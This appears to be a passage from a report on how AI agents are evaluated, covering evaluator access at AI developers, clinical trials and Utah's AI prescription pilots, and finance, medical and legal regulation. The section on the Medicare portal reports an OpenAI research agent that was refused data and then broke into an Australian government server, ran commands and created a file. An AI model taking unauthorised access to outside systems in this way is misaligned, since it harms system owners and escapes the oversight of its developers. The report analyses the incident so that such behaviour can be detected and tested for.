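Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, so anyone can check their claims. Publishing logs is harder for a company whose logs contain trade secrets or customers' data. Published logs can also leak a benchmark's answers to future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

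A developer that controls access to the logs may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning but required its own legal and communications teams to approve METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

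METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published in October 2026, describes how outside assessors should judge whether developers could lose control of their own AI systems. Assessors would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse ones, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

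The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risk, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

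These terms are a clear improvement on an earlier agreement, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under that agreement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust that it would have tolerated a harsher verdict. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

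OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

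There is also a case against relying on trusted insiders at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring these risks, so it can't develop safety standards if it depends on opaque judgement. That is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, but it doesn't justify publishing a patient's medical record. In such cases, evaluators could at least publish their rubrics, error rates and a list of what they weren't allowed to see.

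Access to a developer's systems also doesn't let an evaluator see everything the developer's customers do. Anthropic doesn't give even METR access to customer data. An outside evaluator who wanted to read the logs of the clinic's agent would have to ask the clinic, which would first need a way to protect its patients' details.

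## Evidence from trials and real use

The clinic's logs could show that its agent checked every kidney result without showing whether patients are better off. Some may end up in hospital because no clinician has seen them for a year, while others may stay well because they no longer run out of pills. To find out, someone has to follow real patients and compare them with similar patients whose prescriptions the agent didn't renew.

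### What each design can show

Five kinds of evidence come from real work. The table lists them from strongest to weakest for showing that the agent caused a result.

| Design | Did the agent cause it? | How often does it happen? | Which harms can it reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Yes, apart from chance | Yes, for people like those in the trial | Common ones that appear during the trial |
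| Staged roll-out with a comparison group | Probably, if both groups would otherwise have changed alike | Yes, for the sites involved | Common ones, and some rarer ones if the roll-out is large |
| Shadow running (the agent proposes and people act) | No | Only how often it proposes a mistake | None directly |
| Monitoring after release | Rarely | Yes, if somebody checks a random sample | Rarer and later ones |
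| Incident reports | Sometimes, for a single case | No | Severe or strange ones that somebody noticed |

In a randomized trial, the clinic would randomly assign each patient to its staff or to the agent. The two groups would be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large difference in hospital admissions would almost certainly be due to the agent.

But trials are usually too small to study rare harms. Suppose staff make a serious mistake with 1 patient in 1,000 and the agent does with 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

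A staged roll-out is often easier to arrange. A company introduces the agent at some clinics before others and calculates

effect = (change at clinics with the agent) − (change at clinics without it)

If wrong renewals fall from 40 to 25 per 1,000 at the clinics with the agent, and from 40 to 35 elsewhere, the agent's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 10 fewer per 1,000. Subtracting one fall from the other removes the effect of anything that changed all the clinics equally, such as a new national guideline. The estimate is wrong if the first clinics to volunteer were already improving faster than the rest. A law firm or a bank could use either design. For example, a law firm could assign cases at random to lawyers with and without an agent and count missed deadlines.

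Shadow running exposes the agent to real requests, including the scanned letters missing from tidy test records, without letting it act on them. Because the agent doesn't act, shadow running can't show how it copes with the consequences of its own actions.

For rare harms, the order in the table is nearly reversed. An agent that handles 10,000 renewals a month will handle as many in five months as the whole trial included, so monitoring can find problems that the trial would miss.

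### Two comparisons from medicine

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model called AI Consult during ordinary visits. The model flags possible errors to the clinician, who decides what to do, so it is an assistant, not an autonomous agent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In ratings by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

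The comparison group matters here because Penda was already improving. An earlier rule-based system had coincided with other work on quality, and together they had a large effect, but it is hard to say how much came from the software. Adoption, which a benchmark wouldn't measure, also matters because a tool can't prevent errors in visits where nobody uses it. Clinicians used an early version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits.

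Fewer errors in the study should mean less harm to patients, but an error rating is not a health outcome. The tool also comments on documentation, so some of the improvement could come from better notes rather than better care. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model and had an interest in the result.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began requiring advance approval for 41 services in six states, with private companies using AI to check the paperwork. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), researchers used more than 310 million patient records to compare those states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted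 services by 19.5%.

This is good evidence that the programme reduced treatment. It doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because requiring approval could have the same effect if people checked all the paperwork. Measuring the AI's effect separately would take a third group of states with the same requirement but no AI. The researchers also can't yet say whether the missing treatment was wasteful or necessary, so a 15% fall could be a success or a serious harm.

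TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the service's first three months, the government asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems, including delays and technical failures, or provide plans to correct them.

### Utah's prescription pilot

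A pilot in Utah is much closer to the clinic example. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has let people in the state renew prescriptions through an AI system for $4. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the system confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor.

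The pilot covers about 190 medicines, and human review decreases in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that, for each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription is sent and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Under the 3 ÷ n rule described earlier, 250 reviews without a serious mistake would rule out only serious-mistake rates above 1.2%. Another 1,000 without one would lower that bound to 0.24%, but any patient affected by a mistake in that stage would already have the drug by the time a physician reviewed the request.

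TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months, when physicians reviewed every decision.

| The system's decision | Share of requests | Physicians agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of all decisions. In slightly more than half of the disagreements, they thought the system had been too cautious, which takes more of patients' time but is unlikely to hurt them. In the others, it recommended a renewal but the physician wanted more information first, such as a blood test.

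Doctronic's own figures are higher. It claims 97% agreement with doctors in the pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that, before the launch, Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But choosing a treatment for an urgent complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. The state's 91% is the most relevant of the three figures, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

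From January to September, the system received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but reviewers raised safety concerns about 13 renewals in which both physicians disagreed with the system. That is about 2% of renewals reviewed if they reviewed 600, or 6.5% if they reviewed 200. The count excludes any renewal that worried only one of the two physicians.

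The pilot has no comparison group, so even an exact error rate wouldn't show whether patients are safer with the system. Doctors who renew prescriptions also make mistakes, and sometimes they don't have the patient's full record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this comparison when considering whether Doctronic should have to see patients' existing health records. Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, makes a comparison that favors doctors, saying that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed.

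Both could be right, since some renewals involve a proper visit and others only a quick signature. A trial could settle this by assigning volunteers to Doctronic or to their usual doctor and following both groups for a year.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, criticized the pilot because nobody had planned an independent evaluation after launch. Utah has since begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians.

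Utah has approved a second company, Nolla Health, whose system writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A random 10% check is a reasonable way to estimate how often common mistakes happen, but it can easily miss rare ones. If two prescriptions in a month are dangerous, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the check misses both. This may be acceptable for acne creams and gels, which carry fairly little risk, but it would be much less acceptable for heart drugs.

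### What human approval hides

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician's review of every refill ensured the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). This is a fair argument about the patients in that phase, but it applies only to the system working with a physician, whom the later phases are meant to remove.

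Suppose the clinic's agent wrongly proposes a renewal in 5% of cases and a clinician catches four out of five of these mistakes, so only 1% of patients get a wrong renewal. If the clinic looks only at its prescription records, it may conclude that the agent is ready to work alone. Without the clinician's review, the rate would rise to 5%. The clinic should therefore keep every original proposal, including the ones the clinician rejected or changed.

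Recording the corrections isn't enough if the clinician misses most of the mistakes. People who check a usually correct system may start to approve whatever it proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. Critics of the US Medicare programme say a clinician's final sign-off can't overcome this bias, especially under a heavy workload. They may well be right, but the study of that programme didn't measure automation bias.

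For a random share of requests, the clinic could have clinicians decide before they see the agent's proposal. If clinicians agree with the agent 97% of the time when they see its proposal first and 88% when they don't, the proposal is influencing them. The clinic could also include requests for invented patients with failing kidneys, block those prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the clinicians approve.

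A reviewer who lacks the same fact as the system can also make the same mistake. In Utah's results, physicians working from the information the system had gathered agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in public materials to show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some physicians did ask for a missing blood test, but one who assumes that the system would have flagged a problem will approve the renewal, and the approval will count as agreement.

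A second reviewer can help estimate how many problems both reviewers missed. Suppose one physician flags 20 unsafe renewals, another flags 26, and 13 are on both lists. The second physician found 13 of the first one's 20, or 65%. If that physician finds 65% of all unsafe renewals, there are about 40 in total (26 ÷ 0.65). The two lists together contain 33, so both physicians missed about 7. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if the reviewers are independent and their flags are correct. If neither can see the blood tests, both will miss every problem that only those tests would reveal, and the estimate will be too low.

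### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered an Australian government server. Nobody was approving its actions. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released in parliament.

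Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it got the server to run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or deleted anything.

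| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the server |
| 24 September | News of the breach is public |

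OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the incident and another four to report it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay deeply disappointing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The agent would have passed a test of task success if it had returned the right spending figures. A check of the end state would have covered files in the test environment but not a new file on a server in Australia.

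OpenAI found the agent's actions by reviewing existing records of old runs. A monitor that flagged commands sent to outside servers might have caught the intrusion the day it happened. Evaluators could also have tested for this behaviour in advance by giving the agent a research question, blocking the data it needed and placing an insecure copy of a government website within reach. They would have to judge what the agent did when it was refused access, whatever its final answer.

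### Why incidents don't add up to a rate

The breach proves that an agent with an ordinary research task can break into a server, but not how often this happens. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) distinguishes discovering a failure from measuring its prevalence. A claim about prevalence needs a defined population of runs, a method of sampling them and, as the denominator, the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred.

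OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, many of which may have offered no opportunity for a break-in. Dividing the handful of incidents by all of these runs gives a tiny rate. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could reach the internet and a website refused it the data it needed. That number could be thousands of times smaller, which would make the rate thousands of times higher.

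The numerator, the number of incidents, is just as uncertain. An incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that an agent was responsible and reports it. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient who felt dizzy and went to a hospital might never connect the dizziness with the prescription renewal. A count could also rise because agents are causing more harm, doing more work or facing closer scrutiny.

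Harm can also take months to appear. Utah published its five-month results in May, but Doctronic renews prescriptions for up to 90 days, so a patient who got a renewal in April could still have had pills left in June. Two of the drugs on the list, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, need blood tests for safe use. A patient whose levothyroxine dose is slightly too high may feel fine for a long time while the risk of heart rhythm problems and bone loss grows.

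By then the patient may have a new doctor, and the system may have changed. To deal with this, the clinic could record which version handled each renewal and check hospital records for these patients and a comparison group six and twelve months later. Utah's agreement makes this harder by relieving Doctronic of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request.

Smith fears that nothing will happen "until we have some deaths". Deaths are easier to count than unsuitable renewals, but they are a very late signal. A missing blood test is a much earlier signal, which the clinic can count on the day of the renewal.

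### From evidence to a decision

Companies have to decide what to do before all this evidence is available. Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that product teams often treat an evaluation result as proof of more than it measured. They say a team may confuse finding a problem with measuring how common it is, overlook risks that come from the product's own tools and permissions, or test under unrealistic conditions. It may also trust the agent's own report of what it did, apply a result to a changed version of the product, or take evidence that is adequate for one decision and use it to justify another.

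The paper draws on its writers' experience, earlier research and twelve invented products, such as a shopping assistant and a clinical note-taker. Its list of mistakes is useful, but the paper includes no survey, interviews or observation of teams at work, so it can't show how common those mistakes are, even at Microsoft.

Different decisions need different evidence. The Australian government needed only one confirmed break-in to justify repairing its server. Utah needs much more evidence before it lets Doctronic's system renew heart drugs on its own, including the system's error rate for those drugs without a physician's corrections and some follow-up of patients' health.

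Palia and colleagues suggest that teams write a short record for each claim, listing the exact product version, the claim, the evidence, what the evidence leaves open, the decision that depends on it, and the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty. For Utah, a team could write that the five-month results partly support the claim that physicians accept the system's renewals given the information it gathers. The team would also note that the results don't establish whether that information is sufficient, and that the decision to end physician review depends on whether it is.

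Teams could easily fill in the record and carry on as before, and Palia and colleagues warn that it could become "compliance theater". They say the record should remain a proposal until studies show that it changes claims, tests or decisions. A company with many products could run such a study by assigning the record to a random half of its teams and comparing what the two halves release.

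## Who sets the standard in finance, medicine and law

Palia and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about an agent to name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty. The maker of a shopping assistant can choose that person, but a bank, hospital or law firm has less freedom because laws, regulators and professional bodies already decide who must check its work and who is liable when it goes wrong. Most of these rules were written before AI agents existed, and some fit them better than others.

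The table gives short answers for the United States.

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable conduct? | Regulators in general terms, and each firm in detail | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, and the medical profession for clinicians | State courts, with advice from bar associations |
| Who must produce the evidence? | The bank or broker, even if it bought the agent | The manufacturer, if the software counts as a device | The lawyer who uses the agent |
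| Who reviews it independently? | The bank's own validators, then examiners | The FDA, for devices that need its clearance or approval | The judge and the opposing side, if the work reaches a court |
| Who answers for harm? | The firm | The clinician, the hospital and sometimes the manufacturer | The lawyer |

### Finance: validation and independent challenge

Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. The guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, describes three parts of validation.

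Validators first assess the conceptual soundness of a bank's model by asking why the method should work, what it assumes and whether the data represent the bank's own borrowers. The bank then monitors the model in use, because customers and markets change. It also compares the model's forecasts with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default and 60 defaulted instead of the expected 30, the bank has to find out why.

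SR 11-7 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who are objective, know enough to find the model's weaknesses, and have enough influence to get it changed. Developers can do some of the testing, but someone with no stake in the result has to review their tests.

SR 11-7's requirement for independent challenge would suit agents well. In the earlier clinic example, the developer had an incentive to call a skipped kidney check minor after seeing the results, and an independent validator could reject that label. Other parts of SR 11-7 are harder to apply. A bank that rents a language model usually can't examine its training data. An agent that moves money also doesn't produce a forecast that the bank can compare with later events, so validators would have to examine the agent's actions.

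Tian and colleagues, who work for a Chinese financial-data company, show how this might look for investment research. They score an agent's report and its steps separately, and give a further verdict on the evaluation itself:

v = h_I × h_R × h_E × h_G

The four factors, each 1 or 0, record whether the evaluator matched the right inputs to the task, the reference information was correct, the evidence was complete, and the grading followed the rules. If any of the first three checks fails, the agent gets no score until somebody examines the problem. A bank could easily adopt this rule, which would prevent a broken test from counting for or against an agent. The bank would still need independent validators, because the same team designed the criteria and ran the evaluation.

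### The 2026 revision leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, in a joint decision with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new version still includes independent challenge, according to a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

But the new guidance, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies promise to ask the industry for information about such AI. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. Supervisors can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026).

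Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers a statistical model that estimates a borrower's risk but not an agent that reads the estimate and approves the loan. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a bank's use of agents is still subject to general expectations for managing risk. An opinion article in American Banker argues that bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves. Both are right, because a bank that uses an agent carelessly can still get into trouble, but the guidance doesn't describe what a careful test of an agent would involve.

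### What bank examiners ask about agents

In October 2026, Reuters reported that the three agencies were nevertheless questioning banks about agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, carried by Khaleej Times, 2026). Unnamed sources said the agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions, and how banks can shut them down. All three agencies declined to comment.

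On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists its six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners would look at what the agent may do, what harm a failure could cause, what restrains the agent, who watches it, how the bank would recover, and how the bank knows its controls work.

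The part on purpose addresses corrupt success. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank could define an agent's limits in testable terms. Examiners may treat activity outside those limits as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable." Suppose a bank approves an agent only to answer questions about fees, and the agent issues a fee refund that the bank owed the customer. The run would pass a check of the final balance, but an examiner might still fail it because the agent moved money without authority.

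The OCC advises examiners to judge risk by what an agent can do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four example levels of risk, but the OCC doesn't attach fixed controls to any of them. Two banks could therefore put the same agent at the same level and test it differently.

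The OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough to validate it if its outputs vary or its provider keeps changing it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. The experiments with repeated runs support this.

A person who approves an agent's actions needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject them. Just clicking a button provides little oversight. This requirement resembles effective challenge in SR 11-7, but it applies to single actions as well as the whole system. Banks should also consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

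The framework's weakness is that it doesn't require any of this. The OCC tells examiners what a bank "may" or "could" do, sets no new expectations, and says banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Contracts may matter more, because their terms bind a provider regardless of what an examiner thinks. Mayer Brown advises banks to write an agent's limits into the contract with its provider, including the exact threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person.

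### Brokers and Singapore's banks

FINRA is the industry body that regulates US brokers. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in an October speech that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (reported in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). A broker therefore has to supervise an agent's work just as it supervises the work of its staff.

FINRA is less definite about how to do this. Its *GenAI* says only that firms "may wish to consider" tracking an agent's actions and restricting its behaviour. FINRA's 2026 oversight report discusses keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The oversight report also warns that agents may exceed the user's authority. In January, FINRA added that an agent's many steps can be hard to reconstruct after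 something goes wrong (Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026)).

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further. Its proposals in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) already covered agents. The final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks. Institutions must keep an inventory of their AI systems that names the people accountable for them. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that another company built or runs (The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026)).

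Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the guidelines on basic governance and until October 2028 to meet those on testing, monitoring and other controls. MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on AI agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). To help fill in the details, 24 banks, insurers and other companies, led by MAS, wrote a set of handbooks that covers agents (The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). These firms know how the work is done, but they also have an interest in standards they can meet cheaply.

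All these rules are written for agents that work for the financial firm, but customers are beginning to use their own agents. In November, MAS announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank check an agent's identity and what its owner has authorized it to do. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said some people already give agents their account passwords, and advised against it (The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

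In the United States, a customer who gives an AI agent access to an account might have to bear the loss if the agent makes a mistaken payment. Federal rules protect consumers from unauthorized electronic transfers, but generally not from transfers made by a person they gave access to. The rules predate AI agents, and it isn't obvious whether a program counts as such a person.

### Medicine: what the software is for

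The FDA's authority over software depends on the software's intended use, meaning the purpose for which the seller offers it. The agency infers this purpose from labels, advertising and other evidence. Software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device. The same language model could therefore be an ordinary product when sold for drafting letters and a medical device when sold for choosing doses.

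In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

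The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gives one specific recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it generally won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An agent that advises the clinic's staff to renew a prescription and shows them the kidney result might qualify for the exemption. An agent that renews the prescription itself, as in Runs A and B, can't qualify because no professional reviews the basis for its decision. Utah's pilot moves in stages from agents that advise professionals towards agents that renew prescriptions themselves.

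The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the recommendation, but not that they do so. A tool might meet all four conditions and still be used in a clinic where busy staff approve everything. Automation bias would then remove the protection that justified the exemption, but the tool would still be legally exempt.

If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer has to produce evidence that it works. In 2017, an international group of regulators that includes the FDA described three kinds of evidence. For the clinic's agent, the manufacturer would first show that kidney function is a good guide to whether the drug is safe. It would then show that the agent reads kidney results correctly, which the group calls analytical validation. Finally, it would show that using the agent's output achieves its purpose for the intended patients in real care, which the group calls clinical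 validation. An agent could pass the first two tests and fail the last, for instance because many patients' results are in scanned letters that it never receives.

The FDA doesn't always require a clinical trial. Most AI devices have reached the US market because the manufacturer showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. That comparison is reasonable for another program that measures the same thing on a scan, but it would be a poor basis for approving an agent that can take actions no earlier device could.

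Frequent updates are another difficulty. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan lists the changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. But if the clinic's agent runs on another company's language model, the agent's manufacturer may not know what will change in that model or when.

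### The clinician's duty of care

Doctors remain responsible for their patients whether or not the software counts as a medical device. US courts generally ask whether a doctor acted with the care a reasonably competent colleague would have used, and usually rely on other doctors' testimony to decide. The profession therefore defines acceptable conduct case by case, often years after the harm.

In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised that doctors who use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to explain why they followed one. On this view, a doctor who could have opened a kidney result has a weak defence if they relied on an agent's report that it was normal.

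Holding the doctor responsible for a renewal they sign is fair when they have the blood test result and the time to read it. It is much less fair if the hospital gives one doctor 400 proposed renewals a day, or if the agent's summary leaves out the blood test. The hospital chose the workload and the manufacturer chose what the summary includes, so a rule that holds only the doctor responsible would blame the person with the least control over either. Patients can also sue hospitals and manufacturers, but this may be difficult.

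Thorough FDA review of a medical device can make it harder for an injured patient to sue the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims against the makers of devices approved through the FDA's most demanding process. The argument for this rule is that a jury shouldn't overturn an expert agency's judgment, but if the agency makes a mistake, an injured patient may go uncompensated.

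### Law: the lawyer who signs

State courts regulate American lawyers, mostly through rules based on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), from the ABA's ethics committee, explains how these rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but the duties it discusses are binding wherever a state has adopted them.

A lawyer's duty of competence requires a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can do and how it fails. The duty of supervision requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure staff follow them. The duty of candour forbids false statements to a court and requires the lawyer to correct them. Before filing anything, the lawyer therefore has to check the AI's citations and arguments and look for important authorities it left out. An agent that searches a firm's files could also breach confidentiality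 by exposing one client's information to another.

The amount of checking the committee requires depends on the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

This amounts to validating the tool on a sample, but the committee doesn't say how large the sample should be. Under the 3 ÷ n rule, a sample of 60 summaries with no errors rules out only error rates above about 5%, so in a set of 2,000 contracts, about 100 summaries could still be wrong. That might be acceptable for a first look at a company's leases, but not if one missed clause could stop a merger. The sample also has to resemble the other contracts.

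In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He hadn't read the final text before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

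The breach was therefore the lawyer's failure to open the cases. Using ChatGPT was not a breach, nor was failing to foresee that it would invent quotations, which he said he hadn't known could happen. Asking more models to check the text didn't count as verification. This is sensible, because the duty to open the cases was the lawyer's, and apparently none of the tools opened them successfully.

A lawyer who cited cases without reading them would have broken the same rule even if every case were real, but would almost certainly escape punishment. This is the legal version of Run B. Courts see the brief but not the steps that produced it, so they usually discover a skipped check only when it has caused an error.

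Even then they may rely on luck. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* hadn't noticed the fabricated quotations, which was partly why the court refused to award them their legal fees. Much legal work gets even less independent review. No judge checks a contract or a letter of advice when it's written, and the client may learn years later that an agent misread a deadline. The client can then sue for malpractice, but has to show that the mistake caused a loss.

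### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers certain uses of AI in all three fields. It divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

In finance, the high-risk category covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. In law, it covers systems that help a judge research and apply the law, but generally not the same kind of system in a law firm. In medicine, it covers systems that triage emergency patients and, in the 2024 text, AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The clinic's agent would probably be in this last group because it makes decisions about treatment.

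Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically record events over its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how it works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These rules are a useful minimum, but the logs may not be enough to judge a run. For most systems, the Act doesn't list exactly what the log must contain, so a log could record that the agent renewed a prescription but omit the tool result the agent had read. Six months may also be too short, since the harm from an unsuitable drug can take longer to appear.

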